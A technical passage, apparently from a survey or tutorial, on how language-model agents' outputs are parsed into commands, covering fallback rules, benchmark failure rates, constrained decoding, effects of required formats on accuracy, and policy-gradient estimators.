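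A command can also be readable but not permitted. "Double" is a real blackjack move, but Zhai and colleagues' game accepts only "stand" and "hit". In a household task from AgentBench, GPT-4 searched a room for soap without success, then wrote in its action line that the task had failed. This was not a listed action, so the environment replied "Nothing happens". GPT-4 resumed its search, and Liu and colleagues present the run as a success. An invalid command can also crash the software. In a bug report that Zhou and colleagues cite, this happened after a user mistyped a name and the model copied the typo into the name of a tool, producing one that did not exist.

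In the third kind of failure, the parser returns a valid command other than the one the text states. This usually happens because it picks up an option that the reasoning mentions, quotes or rejects, as in "I would hit on 12, but not on 16". Nearest-action matching can make the same error with a negated sentence.

Finally, the output can reach its token limit before the model has finished. Because the command comes after the reasoning, it is the part most likely to be missing. A strict JSON decoder rejects an object without its closing bracket, but a pattern search may find a command that appears in the unfinished reasoning only as an option. The output can also stop partway through the command. For example, "delete reports/2025/drafts" could be cut to "delete reports/2025", which would delete all the reports for that year. Most model interfaces report why generation stopped, so a program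 can check for a cut-off before parsing the output.

A token limit has a larger effect on commands that tend to follow longer reasoning. In the earlier example, text C has probability 0.25 and usually leads to "hit". Suppose C is so long that the limit always cuts it off before the command. The probability of "hit" then falls from 0.52 to 0.32, "stand" falls from 0.42 to 0.395, and unreadable outputs rise from 0.06 to 0.285. "Stand" is now more likely than "hit", although the model and the parser have not changed.

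Misread commands are the hardest of these failures to notice. After a parse failure, the program has no command to execute, so it has to do something unusual, such as raise an error or retry, which it can count. After a misread command, the program continues as normal. The game deals a card, the log records "hit", and a lost hand looks like the result of a poor choice by the model. Suppose a parser reads 5% of the texts that state "hit" as "stand". The command distribution changes to 0.446 for "stand" and 0.494 for "hit", while the rate of parse failures stays at 0.06.

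To find misread commands, someone has to compare the logged texts with the logged commands. If the parser misreads 1% of outputs, a person must check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Running a second, differently designed parser on the same texts takes less work, because a person checks only the outputs on which the two disagree. But this misses any error that both parsers make.

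The model's later output may also provide a clue. If its reasoning stays in the history, the next prompt contains a decision to stand followed by a new card, and the model may comment on the contradiction. This works only when the intended and executed commands have visibly different results.

### Fallback rules are part of the policy

When the parser finds no command, the program still has to do something. Let φ be the probability of a parse failure, and let g(a|s) be the probability that the fallback rule chooses command a. The commands that the environment receives then have the distribution

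π′(a|s) = π(a|s) + φ × g(a|s)

In the blackjack example, the probabilities are 0.42 for "stand", 0.52 for "hit" and 0.06 for φ. Zhai and colleagues choose a random move after a failure, which adds 0.03 to each move and gives 0.45 for "stand" and 0.55 for "hit". If the program always stands after a failure, the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.52.

If the program instead draws new outputs from the same prompt until one is readable, the fallback has the same distribution as the final policy. Substituting π′ for g and solving gives π′(a|s) = π(a|s) / (1 − φ), which is 0.447 for "stand" and 0.553 for "hit". Retrying keeps the ratio between the commands' probabilities but makes some reasoning texts more common among the accepted outputs. Only texts B and C led to unreadable outputs in the example, so text A's share rises from 0.40 to about 0.43.

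These differences are small because only 6% of outputs are unreadable. Suppose the model writes "hit me" in 40% of the outputs that choose to hit, and a developer switches to a parser that accepts only the exact word "hit". The probability of a readable "hit" falls to 0.312, and the probability of a parse failure rises to 0.268.

| Fallback rule | Stand (original parser) | Hit (original parser) | Stand (stricter parser) | Hit (stricter parser) |
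|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal move | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.554 | 0.446 |
| Retry until readable | 0.447 | 0.553 | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| Always stand | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.688 | 0.312 |
| Always hit | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.580 |

With "stand" as the default, an agent that hit slightly more often than not now stands more than two-thirds of the time, even though the model's parameters and its texts have not changed. With "hit" as the default, the stricter parser makes no difference, because every output it loses still becomes "hit". Retrying doesn't remove the bias, since the lost outputs all favoured hitting. With retries, the average number of model calls per turn also rises from 1.06 to 1.37.

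The calculation for retries assumes that each attempt is a new random draw from the same prompt. At temperature zero, an unchanged prompt usually gives the same unreadable text again, so a useful retry has to change the prompt. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs agents with a program that returns the error, asks the model not to repeat it and, after several attempts, recommends a completely different approach. The model then chooses in a new situation, s′, and g(a|s) is its command distribution there. If an error message raised the blackjack model's probability of standing to 0.7, the overall probabilities would be about 0.462 and 0.538. A retry after a missing bracket might therefore change the model's move as well as its format.

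A program can also end the episode when it can't read the output. This is simple, but the risk adds up over many turns. If 6% of turns failed, 46% of ten-turn episodes would end early. The reward for ending early also matters. A blackjack player with 16 against a dealer's nine loses more often than not, so if an unreadable output ended the game with a reward of 0, it would be worth more on average than either legal move. Counting unreadable outputs as losses removes this advantage.

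A program can combine two rules by retrying after a failed attempt and using a default command if every attempt fails. If it tries up to ten times and each attempt fails independently with probability 0.06, it almost never needs the default. With a failure probability of 0.8, it uses the default on about 11% of turns. If the model always answers in the wrong format, the program uses the default on every turn, so the results measure the programmer's choice of default rather than the model's choice of actions.

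If an agent reports a number at each turn, such as a forecast, the program might reuse the last readable value when it can't read an output. If 20% of the outputs are unreadable, at least 20% of the recorded changes are then exactly zero. The recorded forecasts look steadier than the ones in the model's texts, and the record can miss a sudden change if the output containing it was malformed.

### Failure rates in agent benchmarks

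Published failure rates depend on the parser and fallback rule as well as the model. AgentBench (Liu et al., 2023) is useful mainly as history, since its strongest model was GPT-4. It asked for a thought and an action in each output and ran every model at temperature zero. It classed an output as "invalid format" if it did not follow the instructions, and as "invalid action" if the format was right but the action or its arguments were not allowed. Open models ended with an invalid format in 10.4% of cases and an invalid action in 13.6%, compared with 6.0% and 4.6% for commercial models. Running out of turns was more common than either failure, at 36.9% for open models and 24.9% for commercial ones.

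The averages hide large differences between environments, and these partly follow from how each program treated unreadable output.

| AgentBench environment | Treatment of unreadable output | Invalid format | Invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Task fails, with no retry | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| Card game | Five attempts, then a loss | 38.5% | 10.2% |
| Household tasks | Most similar permitted action | 0.0% | 64.1% |
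| Lateral thinking puzzles | A second model reads the text | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the household tasks, the program replaced badly formatted outputs with permitted actions, so the zero there does not show that models followed the format. The database rate comes from a strict check that allowed no second attempt. Liu and colleagues suggest that models also presented SQL in ways they had learned in training, which were close to the required format but did not match it.

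The card game's rate is surprisingly high for a program that allowed five attempts per turn. A game lasts about 30 turns, so if attempts failed independently, roughly 44% of them would have to fail for 38.5% of games to be lost. More likely, some models repeated the same mistake on all five attempts, as expected at temperature zero. Liu and colleagues think the game's long rules confused some models.

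Zhu and colleagues later reran the database tasks with structured tool calls instead of text commands, keeping the original database functions and scoring rule. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, and the score of Llama-2-70B, an open model, rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. From the run records, they conclude that most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain came from fewer parsing failures. But the comparison doesn't isolate the parser's effect, because the new setup also changed the prompt and error handling. On the card game, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 33.7% to 26.9% with the new setup.

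Examples in the prompt may also help a model produce commands the parser can read. On Zheng and colleagues' database tasks, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 19% of the time without examples, 41% with one earlier successful run in its prompt, and 78% with 64. Each example shows the required format along with correct SQL, so part of the gain may come from fewer rejected outputs. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, reached 74% without examples and improved little when given them.

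Parsing problems persist in newer models. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to label the causes of failed runs for four models released in 2025. Parsing failures made up 37.8% of the labels for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16.9% for Gemini-3-Flash. Calls that named a nonexistent tool or had invalid arguments made up 12.9% for GPT-5-mini and 13.6% for Qwen3-235B. A failed run could have several labels, and the percentages are shares of all labels, so they show which problems are common in failed runs but not how often a model produces an unreadable command.

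The highest figure comes from *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 40 tasks with real calendars, email and files. It found an invalid format in 75.0% of failed runs, which is less than a third of all runs, since about 59% passed. The category includes wrong filenames and missing fields in the documents that agents produced, so it can cover runs in which every command was readable. Failed runs had about four and a half of the seven types of problem on average, as the shares for all seven add up to 445%. The study turned the models' reasoning off, so the result may not carry over to agents that reason before each command.

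The software parsed many of the tool calls in that benchmark but could not carry them out. Most calls were operating system commands, and 53.3% of their failures were errors in the command or script itself. Another 27.3% involved missing files or other resources. For reading and writing files, missing resources or wrong paths caused 59.5% of the failures.

Counting only missing commands can overstate an improvement. Zhou and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model produced 380 outputs with no tool call and 428 readable calls with the wrong tool or arguments. After the model was trained on deliberately disturbed inputs, outputs without a call fell to about 240, but wrong calls rose to about 462. Missing calls fell by more than a third, while total failures fell by only 13%, from 808 to 702.

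### When a fallback alters the result of a study

A random fallback can make simulated people look either more realistic or less realistic. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared language models with human players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player chooses to cooperate or defect. In one test, they deliberately replaced 20% of the model-driven players with players who chose at random. On a network where players had different numbers of neighbours, the correlation between simulated and human cooperation over time rose from 0.622 to 0.743. On a network where everyone had about four neighbours and the connections changed each round, it fell from 0.583 to 0.509.

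Random choices also pull the average cooperation rate towards 50%. On a fixed grid, the model-driven players cooperated 29.1% of the time and the human players 36.8%. If a fifth of the simulated choices were random and the other players did not react, the simulated average would rise to 33.3%, closer to the human figure. A random fallback would have a similar effect, although it would spread the random choices across all players and concentrate them in situations where the model tends to write unreadable text. If a study did not report its fallback rule, readers could mistake the rule's effect for a property of the model.

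Unreadable commands can make an agent look safer than it is. If a program does nothing when it can't read a command, a safety test that looks only at executed actions will count an unreadable attempt at something harmful as safe. Zhu and colleagues moved Agent-SafetyBench, which scores the percentage of interactions that are safe, to their structured tool calls while keeping its tasks and scoring. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell by about 10 percentage points, to 21.0%, and Qwen2.5-72B's by about 14 points, to 22.9%. After inspecting the runs, they suggest that the new interface let more actions go through, including unsafe ones that parsing failures or incomplete runs had previously hidden. The new setup changed more than the parser, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

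## Forcing the output to be readable

Constrained decoding prevents most parse failures while the model is still writing. The sampler blocks every token that would break the required format, so the parser can read any completed output. This also changes how often the agent chooses each command, and the resulting frequencies differ from those that retrying would give.

### Blocking tokens one at a time

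The format is usually a grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted text, or a JSON schema that software converts into one. In the version described in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), decoding repeats four steps:

1. An incremental parser reads the unfinished text and lists the tokens that could continue it towards some permitted text.
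2. The sampler sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is known as masking.
3. The sampler rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. The sampler draws a token, and the parser updates its position in the grammar.

The blackjack agent's JSON format allows almost any token inside the thoughts field, but once the action field opens, it allows only tokens that begin "stand" or "hit". If the model gives "hit" a probability of 0.6, "stand" 0.1 and everything else 0.3, masking everything else raises "hit" to about 0.86 and "stand" to about 0.14.

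Tokens often don't line up with the words of a grammar, so the parser also has to keep track of unfinished words. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After the tokens "b" and "v", the next token may begin with "a", "l" or "o", but not with "x".

Masking needs the model's probabilities at every step, so for closed models it has to run on the provider's servers. It now adds fairly little time. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a slowdown by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 with two eight-billion-parameter models on a recent version of vLLM, a program for running language models. The guarantee covers only finished outputs, since a token limit can still cut off a text that was valid so far.

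### Masking and conditioning

Suppose the first token of an output is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If the model continues freely, it reaches a valid ending with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a valid ending | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Probability under masking | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability given that the output is valid | 0.09 | 0.91 |

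Masking removes a token only if no valid ending can follow it. A valid ending can follow either A or B, so A keeps its probability of 0.9, and the sampler then forces the text after A into an ending that the model would rarely have written. Retrying until the output is readable instead samples from the model's distribution conditioned on validity. The joint probability of the token and a valid ending is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B, so outputs with A make up one eleventh of the valid outputs. But only 9.9% of attempts succeed, so each valid output takes about ten attempts on average.

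Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, express the difference with a quantity called expected future grammaticality. For an unfinished text, c is the probability that the model, continuing freely, would end with a valid text. The correct conditional distribution for the next token is

q(yₜ|s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ∝ p(yₜ|s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × c(y₁, …, yₜ)

Masking replaces c with 1 wherever it is above zero. In the example, this treats 0.01 and 0.9 as equal.

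Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a grammar that allows the string 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. They prompted Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. Without constraints, it produced one about 90% of the time, but with masking only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model generated 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only more zeros.

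### Restoring the conditional distribution

Computing c exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is infeasible for the same reason as listing every text an agent could write. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, instead estimates c from its own samples. The first sample uses ordinary masking. After each output, ASAp works backwards through the text, lowers its estimates of c by subtracting the probability of the tokens that the grammar ruled out, and uses the new estimates for the next sample.

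If the texts in the example above are two tokens long, then after one sample starting with A, ASAp uses the correct value of 0.01 for c(A). It still uses 1 for c(B), so A's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.009/0.109, or about 0.083. After the first sample starting with B, A's probability rises to the correct value of 0.091.

ASAp can converge very slowly on longer texts. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 tasks, most of them small programming problems. On a task that combined parts of names, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another that extracted initials, masking produced 363 and ASAp produced 69. ASAp was still far from its target on that task, while masking happened to favour the model's most likely output. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp has to sample each kind of error before it can exclude it, so it becomes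 almost as slow as rejection sampling (retrying) when many errors are possible. ASAp is also a poor fit for agents, because it has to start learning again for each prompt and an agent's prompt changes every turn.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a correction once for each model and grammar. They draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs, label each as valid or invalid, and fit a small model that estimates c from the parser's state, the unfinished word and the candidate token. On grammars for bit-vector expressions and database queries, the resulting distribution was four to five times closer to the target in KL divergence than masking's, and sampling took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to fit the language model itself to the grammar. This improved greedy constrained decoding by 9.8 points on average across three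 tasks, but the method no longer targets the original model's distribution.

Even a sampler that matches the conditional distribution perfectly reproduces the model's mistakes and any harm the format request does to the model's reasoning.

### Do required formats harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with several ways of getting formatted output, including prompt instructions and a "JSON mode" that guarantees valid JSON. On the GSM8K word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text, 74.7% when asked for JSON without specified fields, and 49.3% when the prompt specified the fields. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87.0% to 23.4% with specified fields, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89%. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

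Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors do not explain the losses, because some models lost accuracy with almost no such errors. But they also report parsing errors in 60% of Haiku's JSON outputs on GSM8K, which could account for much of its large drop in accuracy.

The best-known rebuttal is *Say What You Mean*, by Will Kurt of .txt, a company that develops structured-generation software. Kurt objects that the free-text and JSON conditions used different prompts. One JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt also criticizes the use of a second language model to extract answers. On one set of saved outputs from a task that required joining the last letters of four names, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the second model and 61% with a few handwritten patterns.

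Kurt reran three tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts, and constrained output scored slightly higher than free text on all of them: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so the gap is about six answers. These results undermine the claim that constraints cause a large, general loss, but they are weak evidence of a gain. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs* reports that Gemini scored 97.15% on shuffled objects in free text and 86.18% with an enforced schema.

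Studies from 2026 separately measured the effects of requesting a format and of enforcing it, and their results differ on which lowers accuracy more. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic in four formats. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it by masking lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Verma found the opposite pattern on 200 GSM8K problems.

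| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues found that JSON lowered its score on the harder MATH-500 problems by 9.1 points without masking and by 15.6 with it. Since the same model gained from a JSON request in one study and lost in the other, the difference must come from the tasks, prompts or schemas, and neither split is likely to hold in general.

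Such comparisons can easily go wrong. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because its reasoning mode was on and the token limit cut off most answers.

Lee and colleagues found that several newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did about as well or better when asked for a format. But when an XML grammar enforced the format, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem.

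*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a much worse result for Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt required JSON. Fan's prompt required separate fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step, whereas Lee and colleagues' simplest formats had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Responses in Fan's longer format often hit the token limit. Accuracy was 80.7% when a prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose, so the extra content explains only part of the loss.

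Fan concludes that formats do harm when a model has little spare capacity. Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected on the same problems, scoring 88.7% with JSON and 89.3% without. Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a net loss of seven answers out of 133. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate without JSON. "Spare capacity" must therefore mean something other than accuracy, and Fan does not measure it separately. But token limits can't fully explain the losses, since GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the token budget and no cut-off outputs.

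### Leaving the reasoning free

An agent's program only has to read the command, so it can leave the reasoning unconstrained. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a pair of markers, such as << and >>. The model writes freely until it produces the opening marker. The sampler then applies the grammar until the closing marker appears, after which the model can continue reasoning or finish. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) similarly switches to a structured format when the model writes a trigger token.

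Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on word problems with variables in place of numbers, where the answer is a formula. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 29% right with its whole output constrained, 29% when it reasoned and answered without constraints, and 38% with CRANE. The fully constrained outputs averaged 27 tokens, compared with 159 for CRANE, so they contained almost no reasoning. The unconstrained outputs were nearly as long as CRANE's, but only 82% of their formulas were valid, compared with 94% for CRANE. On a logic translation task whose grammar allowed reasoning in comments, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32% unconstrained, 39% fully constrained and 46% with CRANE.

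The paper also proves that some formats limit what a model can compute. If a grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in a fixed number of steps, however long the question is. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can then solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Deciding whether one point in a directed network can be reached from another is believed to be outside this class. Adding room for reasoning before the answer removes the limit. The proof covers only grammars with finitely many outputs, so it doesn't apply to a JSON schema with an unlimited thoughts field.

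Constraining only the command also has a simple effect on the policy. If q(a|s, z) is the masked distribution over commands after reasoning z, then

π(a|s) = Σ p(z|s) × q(a|s, z), summed over all z

Masking the action field leaves the probabilities of the reasoning texts unchanged. In the blackjack example, texts B and C each led to a garbled action field 10% of the time. If the garbling begins at the first token of the move, masking at that token gives 0.427 for "stand" and 0.573 for "hit". Retrying gave 0.447 and 0.553 because it gives text A more weight. Masking is arguably the better choice here, since a tendency to garble the command is weak evidence of how good the reasoning is.

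Calling a model twice, first to solve the problem and then to format the answer, has a similar benefit. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted output in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Letting the model think before a formatted output improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11.

### Which field comes first

A schema with a reasoning field can still prevent the reasoning from affecting the command. If the action field comes first, the model writes the command a before the reasoning z, so the probability of an output is p(a|s) × p(z|s, a). Summing over all reasoning texts leaves p(a|s), the model's probability of giving that command without reasoning. Only reasoning that the model writes before the JSON begins can still affect the command.

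This happened in Tam and colleagues' last-letter test. JSON mode guaranteed valid JSON but did not require the reasoning to come first, and GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every response. So JSON mode scored low on this task partly because the model answered without reasoning first.

The mistake is easy to miss because a JSON parser looks up fields by name, so both orders produce the same parsed object. Software can also reorder fields before the schema reaches the model. In the PyData Global talk *Let Me Structure Freely?* (2025), Khan Academy traced problems with its AI tutor's structured output to the order of entries in Python dictionaries, which frameworks handle in different ways.

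Requiring a tool call may prevent a model from writing out its reasoning. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer hard mathematics problems through a function call, it usually wrote only the function's arguments, and its accuracy was 10%, compared with 60% in free text.

A well-ordered schema can also improve reasoning. In free text, the open model Nemotron 3 Nano tended to fill in a table of answers to logic puzzles before working through the clues. Lee and colleagues found that a JSON reasoning field made it work through the clues first, and its accuracy rose.

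### Valid commands that are still wrong

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders. Each model had to return a JSON object that accepted the order, rejected it for safety or asked for clarification. Every output was valid when the schema was enforced. The table compares enforcing the schema with describing it in the prompt.

| Model | Correct, schema in prompt | Correct, schema enforced | Forbidden orders accepted, schema in prompt | Forbidden orders accepted, schema enforced |
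|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.0% | 81.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 36.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.3% | 30.7% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 45.0% | 41.7% |

The last two columns are shares of all 300 orders. Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Qwen3 was asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and ordered avocado on both. The scoring was strict, so some failures were minor, such as leaving out a default size. Li recommends checking each order against the menu and safety rules before executing it, and asking the customer when a check fails.

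Verma found a similar gap in tool calls. Enforcing a schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of readable calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. The schema did not change accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose calls were already readable. When none of the available tools suited the request, Mistral avoided calling one in only 46% of cases.

A schema can rule out forbidden actions if the program can list the permitted ones in advance. In a game whose legal moves change, the program has to rebuild the list every turn, because a fixed schema would still allow moves that are no longer legal. The list can't ensure that the action agrees with the reasoning, so a blackjack output with "I should stand" in the thoughts field and "hit" in the action field still satisfies the schema.

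Masking can even create this kind of disagreement. Suppose the model reasons that it should double its bet, which the game does not allow, and gives "double" a probability of 0.997, "hit" 0.002 and "stand" 0.001. Without masking, this would almost always cause a visible parse failure, but with masking the agent hits two-thirds of the time and the move looks ordinary in the log. A program with access to the probabilities could record how much probability the mask removed when the model chose the command, here 99.7%, and treat a high value as a failure. The schema could also include an option like "none of these", so that the model has a valid way to decline.

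## Policy gradients when only the parsed command matters

A policy gradient method runs episodes with the current model, then adjusts the parameters so that outputs followed by a high return become more probable. The return depends on the parsed command, but the model gives probabilities only for tokens. The training program can use either the probability of the sampled text or the total probability of all texts that parse to the same command. Both give the same update on average, but using the sampled text is noisier, and the total probability is usually impossible to compute.

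### The text estimator

Consider a single turn, and let R(a) be the return after command a. The expected return is

J = Σ p(y|s) × R(f(y)), summed over all y

The gradient ∇J is the list of derivatives of J with respect to the model's parameters, and it points in the direction in which J rises fastest. The parameters affect J only through p(y|s). Since ∇p = p × ∇log p,

∇J = Σ p(y|s) × R(f(y)) × ∇log p(y|s), summed over all y

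This is an average over texts drawn from the model. A program can therefore sample one text, execute its command, observe the return R and compute

g_text = R × ∇log p(y|s)

The result is an unbiased estimate of ∇J. For an episode with several turns, the program multiplies R by the sum of the gradients from all turns.

The policy gradient formula never differentiates the parser f, so it doesn't matter that f has no useful derivative (changing one letter can turn "hit" into a parse failure). The parser only determines which return goes with which text.

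The argument fails if the parser depends on the parameters being trained. Suppose the agent's own model reads the command from the text, returning a with probability r(a|y). Training then changes how the model reads the command as well as how it writes the text, so the estimator needs a second term, ∇log r(a|y), and becomes R × (∇log p(y|s) + ∇log r(a|y)). Without the second term, it is biased. A separate reader with fixed parameters adds noise to the return but does not bias the estimator.

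The training program must also differentiate the distribution that produced the text, including any temperature or mask. If the program retries until an output is readable, the estimator stays unbiased as long as it includes the gradients of the failed attempts. Dropping them adds an error of E[R] × ∇log(1 − φ), where E[R] is the average return and φ is the probability of a parse failure. In a game that the agent loses more often than it wins, E[R] is negative and the error pushes the model towards unreadable output.

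### The command estimator

If the return depends on the text only through the command, J is also the sum of π(a|s) × R(a) over all commands. The same steps then give a second unbiased estimator:

g_command = R × ∇log π(a|s)

To see how the two are related, differentiate the sum that defines π(a|s) and divide by π(a|s):

∇log π(a|s) = Σ [p(y|s) / π(a|s)] × ∇log p(y|s), summed over all y with f(y) = a

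The fraction in brackets is the probability of text y given that the command was a. The gradient for a command is therefore the average of the text gradients over all texts that parse to it. By the law of total variance,

Var(g_text) = Var(g_command) + Σ π(a|s) × R(a)² × Var(∇log p(y|s) given a), summed over all a

The last term comes from differences between texts with the same command, and it can't be negative.

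Eisenach, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Marginal Policy Gradients*, proved a general version of this result for a different kind of agent. In the battle game *King of Glory*, a player moves or attacks in some direction. The usual program samples a two-dimensional vector from a normal distribution and divides it by its length, so the game receives only the direction. The program samples the length and then discards it, just as a language-model agent samples wording that its parser discards.

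Their theorem applies when rewards and later states depend on an action only through some transformation of it. Under mild technical conditions, an estimator based on the probability of the transformed action has the same mean as the usual estimator and no greater variance. The difference in variance is a return-weighted measure of the information in the action that never reaches the environment. In a simple navigation task, the new estimator had about half the variance of the usual one at the start of training and afterward. It also led to faster learning in that task and more wins in *King of Glory*.

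For a language model, the parser is the transformation. The theorem's condition fails if the reasoning stays in the history, because two texts with the same command can then lead to different later returns. In that case, g_command is biased because it gives a reasoning text no credit for helping on later turns.

### Two texts that lead to the same command

Suppose the model can write two reasoning texts, both of which lead to "hit" and a reward of 1. It writes the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is the only parameter. At θ = 0, the texts are equally likely, and the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The text estimator therefore returns 0.5 or −0.5, with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The mean equals the true gradient, because changing θ can't change the reward. The command estimator always returns 0, because "hit" has probability 1 for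 every θ.

Training programs usually reduce such noise by subtracting a baseline b from the return, so the estimate becomes (R − b) × ∇log p(y|s). The subtraction doesn't change the estimate's mean, because the average of ∇log p(y|s) is zero. In this example, a baseline of 1 makes every estimate 0.

The baseline works perfectly only because every return is the same. Suppose instead that after either text, the model hits or stands with equal probability, and hitting earns 1 while standing earns 0. Even with the best constant baseline, 0.5, the text estimator for θ is either 0.25 or −0.25. The command estimator is still 0 because θ doesn't affect either command's probability.

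| Case | Variance of text estimator | With best constant baseline | Variance of command estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both texts lead to "hit" | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Both commands equally likely after each text | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0 |

In real outputs, most of the randomness is in the reasoning. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) found that reasoning made up 55% to 64% of the tokens in reasoning models' outputs. These tokens were also harder to predict, with an average negative log-probability 1.15 to 1.73 times that of the final-answer tokens. In Zhai and colleagues' agent, the log-probability of the action text rounded to 0.0 in four of five tasks, so nearly all of log p(y|s) came from the reasoning. Zhai and colleagues therefore reduced the weight of the reasoning tokens.

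The exact command estimator is infeasible to compute because, like the command distribution, it requires a sum over all texts. A program could approximate it by drawing extra texts from the same prompt, keeping those that parse to the executed command and averaging their gradients. It would not have to execute the commands in the extra texts, but if the executed command had probability 0.01, it would need about 100 draws for each usable text. Grouping the texts already in a batch by command doesn't help if each command has a fixed return, because adding up the g_text values gives the same total.

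Averaging can also introduce errors. In *Distributions as Actions*, He, Mahmood and White (2025) had the agent output a distribution over actions and the environment sample from it. They proved that this lowers the variance if the value of every distribution is known exactly. In practice, a second network has to learn these values, which is harder than learning the values of single actions. Errors in the learned values can bias the gradient.

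### Reasoning as a hidden variable

The problem is easier when the training data include the correct answer, a*. If the reward is 1 for a* and 0 for anything else, the expected return is π(a*|s), and we know the reward for every possible answer without trying it. Several methods treat the reasoning as a hidden variable and train the model to increase log π(a*|s).

TRICE (Phan et al., 2023) is an early example. Its objective is the average of log π(a*|s) over the training questions, and its gradient is the average of ∇log p(z|s) over reasoning texts that lead to the correct answer. This gradient formula applies the identity behind the command estimator to a single command.

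To sample such texts, TRICE stores one reasoning text for each question, initially generated from a prompt that can include the correct answer as a hint. At each step, the model writes new reasoning without the hint, and this replaces the stored text only if it reaches the correct answer. TRICE then makes the stored text more probable, skipping any question for which it has no correct reasoning yet.

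TRICE also subtracts β times the gradient of the newly written text, where β estimates the model's current accuracy. The subtracted term averages to zero, so it works like a baseline. At 90% accuracy, an update from a correct new text shrinks to a tenth of its size, and an incorrect new text becomes less probable. The noise in the gradient estimate approaches zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

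Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They kept the model's parameters fixed and trained only a set of numbers placed in front of the prompt. STaR, an earlier method, repeatedly trains a model on its own successful reasoning. Rejection sampling draws several texts per question and uses the correct ones.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard (27 reasoning tasks) | GSM8K |
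|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| Training on answers without reasoning | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE did better on GSM8K than training on human-written solutions, which gave 58.6%. Phan and colleagues suggest that such training may teach the model to imitate style more than to reason. But rejection sampling scored even higher than TRICE, so the evidence for TRICE's sampling method is mixed.

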